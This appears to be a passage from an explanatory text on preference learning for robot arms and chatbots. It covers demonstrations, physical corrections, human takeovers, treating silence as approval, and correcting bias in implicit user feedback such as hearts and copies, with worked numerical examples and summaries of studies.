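### Arms that are hard to steer

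The likelihood also assumes that the teacher could have carried out any of the options. With a robot arm, whether this holds depends on the controls. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) lists difficult remote control, robots with many joints and people's cognitive limits among the reasons demonstrations often fall short of what the teacher wants.

In teleoperation, the teacher steers the robot from a distance, for example with a joystick. Palan and colleagues describe these interfaces as noisy and note that many control fewer directions of movement than the robot has. An arm may have seven joints while a simple joystick has two axes, so the teacher has to switch between modes or let software control the rest. The resulting error can be systematic. Suppose the joystick makes the wide detour impossible, so a teacher who wants to protect the laptop takes the middle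 route. A system that accounts for this limit should raise the probability of reward A to 0.73, while one that treats all three routes as possible leaves it at 0.50.

In kinesthetic guidance, the teacher moves the robot arm by hand instead of using a joystick, so they can shape the whole movement directly. But they have to push a heavy arm smoothly while standing next to it. Their reach, their grip and the arm's friction all affect the path, and the system may infer a preference from an unintended wobble or wide swing.

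Keyframes avoid much of this. The teacher moves the arm to a few key poses, such as above the cupboard, beside the laptop and over the table, and the robot records only those. This removes pauses and wobbles, but it also removes information about speed and the path between poses, which a motion planner fills in afterwards. If the teacher records only the cupboard and the table, the planner may draw a straight line over the keyboard. A system that treats this line as a demonstration would raise reward B to 0.88, although the teacher never chose the route. The likelihood should therefore count only the recorded poses.

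Lowering β is the usual way to allow for clumsy controls. This works when errors scatter around what the teacher intended. It does not help when the controls bias every demonstration in the same direction, because the system still reaches the same wrong conclusion, only more slowly.

### When people do not demonstrate what they want

Even with perfect controls, people may not want a robot to behave as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the car drove parts of the track in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. Nobody told them that one of the styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out jerky steering to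 make the replay harder to recognise.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four driving tasks. Overall, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the students' own driving, for example in the distance they kept from other cars. Yet the students generally believed they were choosing their own style. In each task, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46 and 67 per cent had identified their own style wrongly. One student complained that a car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving.

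The study had only 15 students, and its statistical test treated each task as a separate data point, giving about 60 ratings. The effect was significant in two of the four tasks, and in one of the others the students on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. The simulator also did not move, which may have made speed harder to feel.

Later simulator studies mostly point the same way:

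- Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, used a moving simulator and let 14 people adjust the automated car themselves. It ended up slower and smoother than their own driving, with longer gaps to the car in front. Some of the smoothness may come from the software rather than from the settings people chose.
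- Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, found that 28 drivers generally wanted cruise control to keep a larger gap than they kept by hand, although this depended on their driving style.
- In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most participants preferred a more passive style to a replay of their own, and only 18 per cent clearly recognised the replay.

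A car could learn accurately how these people drive and still drive in a way they dislike. Lowering β wouldn't correct this, because a lower β only accounts for more random error, and the gap between how they drive and how they want the car to drive is systematic.

Risk can have a similar effect. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, had people build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In the laboratory, ten people each had ten practice rounds, then built the stable tower in 75 per cent of the recorded trials. Most of the 50 people in an online version also chose the stable tower.

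In another online survey, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light. They could stop, and pay a fine for returning a rental car late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Most said they would stop, even when the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red and accelerating was the better choice on average. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because when one option was far better than the other, people picked it 93 per cent of the time.

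Randomness can't explain the result, even though the towers differed by only one point and a teacher who chose almost at random would have lost little. Under the exponential model, people choose the option with the lower average reward at most half the time, whatever the value of β. Kwon and colleagues replaced this model with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. For gains, a reward R feels like R^α, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9 and the probabilities stay as they are, the certain 20 points feel like 14.8 and the gamble averages 13.2, so the model favours the stable tower. The new model predicted people's choices much better than the exponential one did.

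These were single choices with known odds, and the robot used them to predict people rather than to learn a reward. Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal because they count points, but somebody who likes a sure result isn't necessarily making a mistake. A robot learning a reward should correct for the caution if it is an error and copy it if it is a preference. More demonstrations can't help the robot tell which it is, because the same demonstrations fit both readings.

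### Asking for the right action

A system can fill gaps in its data by requesting demonstrations. Suppose the coffee robot can block the middle route with a box before it asks. Without the box, it should expect a demonstration to remove 0.36 bits of uncertainty, because the teacher might take the middle route and reveal nothing. With the box, the teacher has to choose between the detour and the keyboard, so the expected gain rises to 0.47 bits.

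Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active inverse reinforcement learning in 2009. Their system picks a state, such as one position of the arm, and asks the expert which action is right there. It chooses the state where it is most uncertain about the probabilities with which the expert would take each action. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how this rule can waste questions. In their example, the system faces two states with two actions each:

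| | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action known | 5 or 7, equally likely | 1 | 1.00 |
| Best action unknown | 2 or 3, probably 3 | 2 or 3, probably 3 | 0.86 |

The rule selects the state with the higher score, but the system already knows what to do there. The expert's answer would also hardly help it learn the reward, because with β at 2, as in the example, the expert would take action 1 more than 99.9 per cent of the time whether that action was worth 5 or 7.

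Bajgar and colleagues therefore score questions by expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty that an answer would bring. They use one version for uncertainty about the reward itself and another for uncertainty about where the robot's current behaviour might be losing reward. Learning the reward and learning to act well can require different questions. For example, a robot that already knows to avoid lava does not need to know exactly how bad lava is to act well.

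The second version guarantees that the robot will reach reliably good behaviour after a limited number of answers, on average, even when the expert makes mistakes. The guarantee is very loose. For a grid of 100 squares with at least four actions, the formula allows more than a billion answers, but a variant of the method needed about 50 in the paper's experiment on a grid of that size.

### Asking for whole trajectories

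Asking an expert about one action at a time doesn't suit every task. A driver, for example, would find it easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to label hundreds of unrelated snapshots with the right action. For such tasks, the system can choose where the demonstration starts and let the expert continue from there.

A poor rule for choosing where demonstrations start can keep a system from learning anything useful. In 2023 Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed starting each demonstration where the expert's subsequent actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested this rule on a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally useless, so the expert acts at random and never becomes predictable. The rule chose jail as the start every time, and the system learned nothing useful. When starts were chosen by expected information gain instead, the system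 learned the best behaviour within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs, because this measure doesn't count a random choice between equal options as something to learn.

Asking an expert for a whole trajectory is not always better than asking for single actions. An earlier workshop paper, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), compared the two. The system learned more from one trajectory than from one action. But trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and on a grid with random rewards, the system learned more from the same number of separately chosen actions than from a trajectory. The better request therefore depends on how much effort each requires from the expert.

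These experiments used small grids. The 2026 system that learned Atari games from pixels also requested demonstrations in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. It began with one demonstration, then repeatedly chose a starting point from 100 candidates and received a ten-step demonstration from there. It learned substantially faster than with random starting points. To choose good requests, a system must estimate its uncertainty accurately. On a grid, an older method that was overconfident about its reward estimates stopped improving after about ten requests.

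In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025), a simulated robot finishes its attempt and then asks the expert only about states unlike those already in its data. This cut the number of questions by up to 96 per cent while the robot matched or exceeded the expert's performance. The system copies actions and learns no reward, so it fills gaps in the data but does not determine why the expert acted as they did.

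A system can learn more by choosing the environment, because demonstrations in different environments can separate rewards that look identical in any one of them. Villin and colleagues let the system pick the rules of the expert's environment, such as the position of the walls in a maze. It can try each environment in turn to get a rough estimate, then ask for the one expected to reveal the most. In a test with 100 mazes, a version that skipped the rough estimate did as well with 20 demonstrations as a system that went through the mazes in order did with 100. It often selected mazes with no way to reach a goal. The expert wandered at random in them, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. Choosing between environments didn't help when they all revealed the same things.

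Requests can reduce gaps and repetition, and varied environments can remove some of the ambiguity. But neither can reveal anything about features that don't matter in any of the available environments. Villin and colleagues prove that the resulting error in a new environment can remain no matter how many demonstrations the system collects.

Requests also do not correct the teacher's own errors. The experts in these experiments were simulated and followed the same choice model that the system used to interpret them, generally with a known β. Real people may steer worse from an unfamiliar starting point. A driver asked to merge from a particular spot will still show how they merge, which may not be how they want to be driven. Basu and colleagues concluded that cars also need other kinds of input from their users.

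## What do corrections tell a system, and who starts them?

A correction shows that the teacher wants to change something the robot is doing, and roughly in which direction. The teacher usually starts the correction, so it counts as passive feedback. But teachers can correct only what the robot does, so the robot's behavior strongly influences what it learns, even though it asks no questions. For example, if a robot never carries a cup near a bystander, the teacher will never push it away from one, however much the teacher cares about bystanders.

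A robot can have that influence without choosing a good question. Losey and colleagues' robot always follows the path that looks best under its current weights, and never tries a worse one to see how the person reacts. INQUIRE, described earlier, can request corrections based on how informative they would be. But in most systems, corrections depend on the mistakes the robot happens to make, so they become rarer as it improves.

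### From a push to new weights

In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, worked out how a robot arm could learn from a push and use the lesson in the rest of the same movement. A push acts on one point for a moment, so the robot first has to guess the whole path that the person had in mind. It does this by bending its planned path, ξ_R, into a new one, ξ_H:

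$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

U_H holds the force of the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the change over neighbouring points, so the path curves towards the new position instead of jumping there and back. The number μ sets how far the path bends for a given force.

The robot then compares the features of the two paths and shifts its weights by the difference:

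$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)]$$

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If the bent path stays further from the laptop than the planned path, the weight on distance from the laptop goes up.

This rule follows from the exponential choice model, with an added penalty for effort because people would rather not push. After some approximations the effort penalty drops out, since it doesn't depend on the weights, and the robot looks for the w that maximises

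$$w \cdot [\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)] \;-\; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\lVert w - w_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

The left term grows as the weights favour the person's path over the robot's, and the right term keeps the weights close to their old values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. The robot keeps only this best estimate of the weights, not a full belief over them, so that it can respond while the arm is still moving.

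Suppose the coffee robot scores each path from 0 to 1 on clearance from the laptop and on how upright the cup stays. It initially gives clearance no weight, and α is 0.5. The teacher pushes the arm away from the laptop and accidentally tilts the cup a little.

| Feature | Planned path | Path after push | Change | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
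| Uprightness | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under the old weights, the planned path scored 0.45 and the pushed path 0.35. Under the new weights, they score 0.42 and 0.52, so the robot now chooses the pushed path over the planned one. It replans the rest of the movement with the new weights and doesn't have to copy the pushed path, so it will also keep clear of a second laptop further along. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot that learned in this way was following the desired route round a laptop after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path, without learning any weights, needed more than four.

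Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. People used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning arm than with one that gave way and then returned to its plan, and the learning arm came closer to the desired path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 and the other arm's at 1.7, but they did not find the learning arm any more predictable.

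The tasks were easier than they would be at home. The researchers chose the desired path and showed it to the participants beforehand, so the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. The robot also had only one weight to learn in each task, for a feature it had already been given.

### Changing one weight at a time

When a task has more than one feature, a push can change features the teacher didn't mean to change. In the example above, the robot lowered its weight on keeping the cup upright, which the teacher never intended. A 2018 variant, which Losey and colleagues describe in full, assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, the clearance weight would still rise to 0.3, but the uprightness weight would stay at 0.5.

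In simulation, this helped a clumsy teacher who kept pulling the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. The teacher had to correct the original robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. The two robots performed identically when the teacher was perfectly accurate.

The results with people were more mixed. Twelve participants corrected an arm that carried a cup too high and, in a harder task, also held it at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot learned weights much closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but worse at learning the height. The rule may explain why. If a push meant to lower the cup tilts it more than it lowers it, the robot updates the weight for angle and learns nothing about height.

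In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot moved its weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo things it had learned by mistake. However, they did not use significantly less time or force to correct it, and the two robots followed about equally good paths. The one-at-a-time method therefore improved what the robot learned more clearly than it improved the delivery in progress.

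Both versions also misinterpret pushes about features the robot doesn't represent. If someone pushes the arm because its motor is noisy near their ear, the robot still attributes the push to height or tilt. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that keeping a belief doesn't solve this, because a belief only compares the explanations the robot already has. Their robot estimates how relevant a push is to any of those explanations, and learns less from pushes that fit none of them.

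The update rule also treats each push as separate evidence, but people sometimes push a second time to fix a side effect of the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues for interpreting such pushes together. If a teacher moves the cup away from the laptop and then straightens it, the two pushes together show that the teacher wants the cup upright and away from the laptop.

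### Comparing each input with its neighbours

A robot can avoid relying on a fixed list of features by learning the reward with a neural network. Mehta and Losey (2022) do this for all three kinds of feedback in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, and let the person choose which to give. They assume that what a person shows the robot is better than slightly different versions of the same movement. The robot makes those versions, which the person never sees, by adding smooth random bends to the recorded path. It then trains the network to make the recorded path as likely as possible to be chosen over each altered one under the two-option choice model.

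A demonstration should earn a higher reward than altered copies of itself. A correction should earn a higher reward than both altered copies of the corrected segment and the segment of the robot's own movement that it replaced. When a person compares two clips, the robot adds no other alternatives, because choosing one clip doesn't mean it is better than every similar clip.

The assumption fails when a teacher's errors are systematic. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach across the table, so all their demonstrations stop short of the goal. The network would learn to reward stopping short. The same person could still pick the better of two clips in which the arm goes all the way, so comparisons might expose the error.

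When the researchers gave their method six inputs from simulated teachers, an even mix of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons worked better than any one or two types. Corrections alone also did better than demonstrations alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the teacher gave all the demonstrations before the robot learned anything, whereas each correction responded to what the robot had learned so far. The robot's influence over what the teacher corrected was an advantage here because it directed the corrections to the robot's remaining mistakes.

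Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. With six inputs, Mehta and Losey's method performed significantly better than two of the three comparison methods on every task. It beat the third, which copies the teacher's actions, on only one task. The comparison methods also received different mixtures of feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of the mixture from that of the learning method.

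Learning without features can work less well than learning with the right ones. In another simulation, teachers gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. A rival method given all the relevant features did as well as the neural network or better, depending on the task. When that method was given only the distance to the goal, it treated every correction as information about that distance, and the network generally did better.

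### What the 500 simulated teachers showed

Mehta and Losey also tested whether choosing questions carefully helps. They simulated 500 teachers, each with different weights on three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. Every teacher gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons, but gave no corrections.

In the "passive" version, the robot picked pairs of trajectories at random. In the "active" version, it trained three copies of its reward network and looked for pairs on which the copies made confident but conflicting predictions, since the answer would show which of them was wrong. Both versions drew on the same 1,000 trajectories.

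The robot that chose its questions ended with significantly lower regret than the one that asked at random, and both did better than a robot that had only the demonstration. But with 500 simulated teachers, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The teachers also answered roughly as the robot expected, which favours any method that relies on predicting answers.

Since the "passive" robot asked just as many questions as the "active" one, the test gives no evidence about feedback that people volunteer.

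In the same experiment, DemPref outperformed both versions when it was given all three features. With one feature missing, DemPref's performance got worse as the teachers answered more questions, because it attributed their answers to the two features it had. Well-chosen questions can't correct that mistake, and they may reinforce it by making the robot more confident in the wrong explanation.

### Who calls for help?

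In much recent robotics, a correction lasts longer than a push, because the person takes control, gets the robot out of trouble and hands control back. *I3L* (2026) describes a system in which the human decides when to take over and when to let go. On one of its robots, touching either grip gives the operator command of both arms, the torso and the base, with the robot's commands blending into the operator's over two seconds. The recording therefore includes parts of the robot that the operator may not have wanted to change, and it begins with movement that is partly the robot's.

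Either the human or the robot can start a correction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts two methods that extend DAgger, an earlier algorithm that asks an expert for the right action in situations the robot has reached by itself. In HG-DAgger, an expert watches the robot and takes over when it struggles. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help when its situation appears novel or risky. To detect novelty, it trains several copies of its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into actions, and checks whether they disagree. To assess risk, it estimates its chance of completing the task.

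HG-DAgger is passive in the sense used here. ThriftyDAgger is active when the robot requests help because a situation is new. When it requests help because failure looks likely, the request is closer to asking for rescue than to active learning, even if the robot learns from the person's response. With either method, the person chooses what to do once they have control.

People watching a robot can miss errors if they look away, and even attentive people are slow to correct them. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons had eight people correct a robot arm as it inserted a peg, poured from a cup, and drew and erased a square. People typically stepped in two to four seconds after an error began. An arm moving at 20 centimetres a second would travel 40 to 80 centimetres in that time. Participants also spent about as long correcting flawless movements as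 faulty ones, so a correction doesn't prove that the robot made an error. The researchers suggest that participants began to anticipate errors because they had been told to expect them.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe how late corrections affect learning. If someone grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment but may not learn to stay on the road. In their driving simulator, experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers also expect people to become less attentive as a robot improves and earns their trust.

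One experiment tested the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equally large sets of interventions from a simulated expert. The humanoid scored 4,165 when the interventions came promptly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

A robot that asks for help doesn't need anyone watching, but it can miss errors when its estimated uncertainty is low. Suppose the coffee robot learned only from demonstrations on empty tables. All copies of its policy may then choose the straight route over a laptop, so the robot doesn't classify the situation as novel. It also predicts that it will deliver the cup successfully, so it detects no risk. It ruins the keyboard without asking for help. Training more copies on the same demonstrations may only produce more policies that choose the same route.

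The two arrangements can partly compensate for each other, since a watching person may catch an error the robot makes confidently, and a robot may ask for help while the person is distracted. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second AI agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a human as a safety backstop. But if the agent handles most problems well, the human has little reason to keep watching, and the remaining errors may be the ones that require an attentive person.

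### Most takeovers now train a policy, not a reward

The latest work on takeovers mostly teaches robots what to do without inferring why. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) divides existing methods by how they use the takeover data. Some, including HG-DAgger, add it to a dataset and retrain the whole policy. Others use it for reinforcement learning. A third group leaves the original policy unchanged and learns a residual, an adjustment to the policy's output. The paper's own system updates the residual after each episode while the operator continues to make corrections. Copying corrections this way doesn't produce a reward function that the robot could use to plan a different movement.

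In reinforcement learning, somebody has usually already supplied the reward. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward for completing the task and adds a bonus for the actions people take during interventions, which encourages the robot to explore what they showed it. A separate estimate of the task's value keeps the bonus from spreading backwards to earlier actions. Otherwise, the robot could learn to get into trouble to earn the bonus. As people intervene less, the bonus has less influence and the robot learns mainly from the task reward.

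In tests with a pretrained two-armed robot, the method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans, it succeeded in 70 per cent of ten attempts, compared with 30 per cent for the best competing method. These results show that the robot got better at carrying out known tasks, but they don't show that it can infer a preference missing from its reward.

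The study's observations of people are still useful for reward learning. Eight participants supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than straight after a bad action. The robot's latest action, judged by its likely effect on success, was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. The corrections were also not expert demonstrations. They were further from the best available action than the demonstrations people gave, and the trained robot often ended up with a different but equally successful strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side.

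This makes it hard to decide which actions a takeover should count against. Pang and colleagues treated the movement before a push as an example of what not to do. With one demonstration and four corrections, this reduced the tilt of a delivered cup by about 20 per cent more than learning from the corrected movement alone. But when Teegavarapu and colleagues tried a reinforcement learning method that penalises the moments before an intervention, it failed to learn within the time available when real people supervised it. The tasks and algorithms differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, if people take over in response to several seconds of stalled progress, a method that penalises only the last moment will often penalise the wrong action.

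### When does no correction mean approval?

Spencer and colleagues proposed in 2020 that robots should learn from the absence of interventions as well as from interventions. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the robot learns a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed) that assigns a high cost to situations just before an intervention and a low cost to situations where nobody intervened.

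Treating silence as approval can fail badly when experts react slowly, but it is not always harmful. Zhu and colleagues tested it with human experts who often intervened late. On a simulated motorway, the car drove faster than with nearly every other method and crashed or left the road in every run, compared with 85 per cent of runs for HG-DAgger, which ignores silence. The method had counted stretches of bad driving as approved because the expert had not yet reacted to them. On a roundabout, it failed in 30 per cent of runs and HG-DAgger in 36 per cent, and at a junction the two were almost level.

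Zhu and colleagues model an expert who steps in once recent errors add up to more than the expert tolerates. Suppose a car makes an error of 0.05 at each of 30 steps, for a total of 1.5. An attentive expert with a tolerance of 1 would intervene, and a distracted one with a tolerance of 3 would not. Under this model, a lack of intervention means only that the total error stayed within the expert's tolerance at the time.

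Learning from Delayed Intervention uses each expert's tolerance to decide which stretches it can compare. If a distracted expert with a tolerance of 3 took over during one stretch, that stretch had a cost above 3. If an attentive expert with a tolerance of 1 left another stretch alone, that stretch had a cost of at most 1, so the second stretch was better. But if the attentive expert took over and the distracted one did not, either stretch could have the higher cost, so the method does not rank them.

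After each takeover, the researchers asked experts how serious the situation had become, from a minor mistake to an unavoidable crash, to find out their tolerance. This adds a request to feedback that the expert started. With these answers, the failure rate on the motorway fell to 34 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for rougher labels based on the tolerance that experts had been asked to aim for. The comparisons were not enough by themselves, because the car failed 99 per cent of the time without extra training on slightly altered expert actions.

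Even an attentive person may leave mistakes uncorrected. The people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues observed tolerated poor actions while the robot was still making progress, so their silence was better evidence about overall progress than about any single action. A teacher will also leave a cup slightly tilted if correcting it by pushing the robot's arm takes more effort than they think it is worth.

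A robot can read a person's silence as approval only if the person was watching, had time to react and had an easy way to intervene. Even then, silence is stronger evidence against large errors than small ones. An owner who has a hand free and silently watches the cup pass slowly over the keyboard probably doesn't mind, but the robot can learn little from that about whether they would have liked the cup two centimetres lower.

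## What can be learned from the traces that users of language models leave?

Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary and gets three pages may type "shorter", press thumbs-down, trim the text by hand, or skim it and leave. The company that runs the chatbot can record all of these reactions. Like a push on a robot arm, they are passive feedback, since the system did not choose what to ask about. Only the typed request, which the user volunteers, and the thumbs-down, given through a permanent button, are meant as messages. Software merely observes the trimming and leaving.

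| Trace | How the system gets it | What the user is probably doing |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | Volunteered | Trying again for a better answer |
| Complaint or correction | Volunteered | Telling the model what went wrong |
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | Invited | Rating the answer |
| Edit to the model's draft | Observed | Finishing their own document |
| Copying or sharing an answer | Observed | Using the answer |
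| Scrolling, cursor movement, gaze | Observed | Reading |

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) infer preferences from web posts and reviews, whose writers weren't reacting to a model.

Users often give feedback in the conversation itself. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people test models against each other, and WildChat from a service that gave free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, though praise was rare in both collections. Labelling by hand is slow, so most studies use a language model to find the feedback. Using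 the researchers' own prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the messages they had labelled as feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

Buttons produce far less feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1 per cent of its messages.

### From a reaction to a training label

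The simplest way to train a chatbot on users' reactions is to make answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. This uses only whether a reaction was positive or negative. A second approach also uses the wording of the reaction. A stronger model rewrites the answer in light of the complaint, and the chatbot then learns to give the rewritten answer straight away.

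*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) works at the level of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. It scores each token of the original answer by how much the user's follow-up changes its probability:

$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here x is the request, o is the follow-up, yᵢ is the token being scored, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer up to that token, and π is the model's probability for a token. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets an answer that begins "Well", and complains. If "Well" has a probability of 0.30 without the complaint in the model's context and 0.003 with it, the score is log(0.01), or −4.6, and training makes that opening less likely. This method needs no separate reward model, but the model has to interpret the complaint correctly.

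All of these conversions assume that people intervene to get something they will like better. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that, on average, users will be more satisfied with the answer after a feedback message than with the one before it. This can fail in individual conversations. The model may misunderstand, the user's goal may change, or the follow-up may be the next step of the task, such as "now translate it into French", rather than a complaint about the last answer.

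### When clicks misstate approval

Users who click may give a skewed picture even when every click is sincere, like the owner who commented mainly on bad coffee deliveries. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 800 are pleased with it. Pleased users click thumbs-up 5 per cent of the time, and displeased users click thumbs-down 20 per cent of the time.

| | Users | Click rate | Clicks | No click |
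|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 800 | 5% | 40 up | 760 |
| Displeased | 200 | 20% | 40 down | 160 |

Of the clicks, 50 per cent are approving, though 80 per cent of the users were pleased. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because a million users with the same clicking habits would produce the same 50 per cent.

Counting each thumbs-up 20 times and each thumbs-down five times would recover the 800 pleased and 200 displeased users, but the company can't work out the click rates behind those weights from the clicks alone. It would also see 40 of each if 200 users were pleased and clicked at 20 per cent, while 800 were displeased and clicked at 5 per cent. It could tell these cases apart by asking a random sample of users whether they were pleased, provided that most of them answered.

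The problem gets worse when the interface records only signs of approval, such as hearts or copying. The company then sees 40 positive reactions and 960 users who did nothing. If it counts those 960 as displeased, it estimates approval at 4 per cent, although 760 of them were pleased.

Click rates can vary with the kind of answer, so they can mislead a company even if it doesn't need an accurate overall figure and only wants to know which of two answers people prefer. Suppose a factual answer pleases 90 per cent of its readers and 2 per cent of those pleased leave a heart, while a warm goodbye pleases 60 per cent and 10 per cent of those pleased leave one. Then 1.8 per cent of readers leave a heart for the factual answer and 6 per cent for the goodbye. A model trained on hearts would learn to favour the goodbye.

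### Estimating who would have clicked

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing negatives and the unequal click rates together. In its model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy in that situation. A copy therefore identifies users who meet both conditions. The other three groups look identical in the logs: users who liked the answer but weren't inclined to copy, users who were inclined to copy but didn't like the answer, and users who neither liked it nor were inclined to copy.

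The method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities from the text of each request and answer. One is p, the probability that the user likes the answer, and the other is t, the probability that the user is inclined to copy. If the user does not copy, the probability that they liked the answer anyway is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

With p at 0.8 and t at 0.05, the share of silent users who were pleased is 79 per cent, the same as the 760 among 960 in the example above. If t is 0.9, as it might be when people ask a factual question in order to paste the answer into a document, the share falls to 29 per cent. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence of dislike where people usually copy what they like.

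Training uses these probabilities as partial labels. An uncopied answer with a probability of 79 per cent counts as 0.79 of a liked example and 0.21 of a disliked one. Two small neural networks on top of a fixed language model estimate p and t. The method computes the labels, adjusts both networks to fit them, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one they would use if they knew every user's true preference. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are already correct, but these come from the networks being trained. Copying data can determine only the product of p and t. A copy rate of 4 per cent could mean that 80 per cent of people like an answer and 5 per cent of those copy it, or that 5 per cent like it and 80 per cent of those copy it. The formulas treat p and t symmetrically, so the networks need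 information besides the clicks to distinguish them. The proof also assumes that liking a given answer doesn't affect the inclination to act, but displeased users in the thumbs example were four times as likely to click. Finally, it assumes that a copy always signals approval, which a misclick violates, as the researchers acknowledge.

The test of the method used three datasets of rated answers, with simulated clicks. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true ratings and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average rating.

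| Dataset | No click counted as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did much better than the uncorrected method, which treats silence as dislike, but only modestly better than the best existing correction. Corrections mattered most when clicks were rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the uncorrected method was about 0.65 when 10 per cent of liked answers drew a click, and 0.10 when 90 per cent did. Language models trained with its rewards also gave safer answers to harmful requests, as judged by another language model.

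The simulation was an easier test than real chatbot logs would be. How likely simulated users were to act depended on whether they liked the answer, and the researchers then adjusted the number of positive clicks at random. That likelihood did not depend on whether the conversation was a factual question or a casual chat, although that difference was the main reason for building the method. To score a test on real logs, researchers would need to request ratings for some of the answers.

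### Hearts at Meta, thumbs at OpenAI

Meta has trained a chatbot on real clicks. Han and colleagues built a reward model from a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts. They labelled every message without a heart as zero, with no correction, but the reward model still predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users left hearts.

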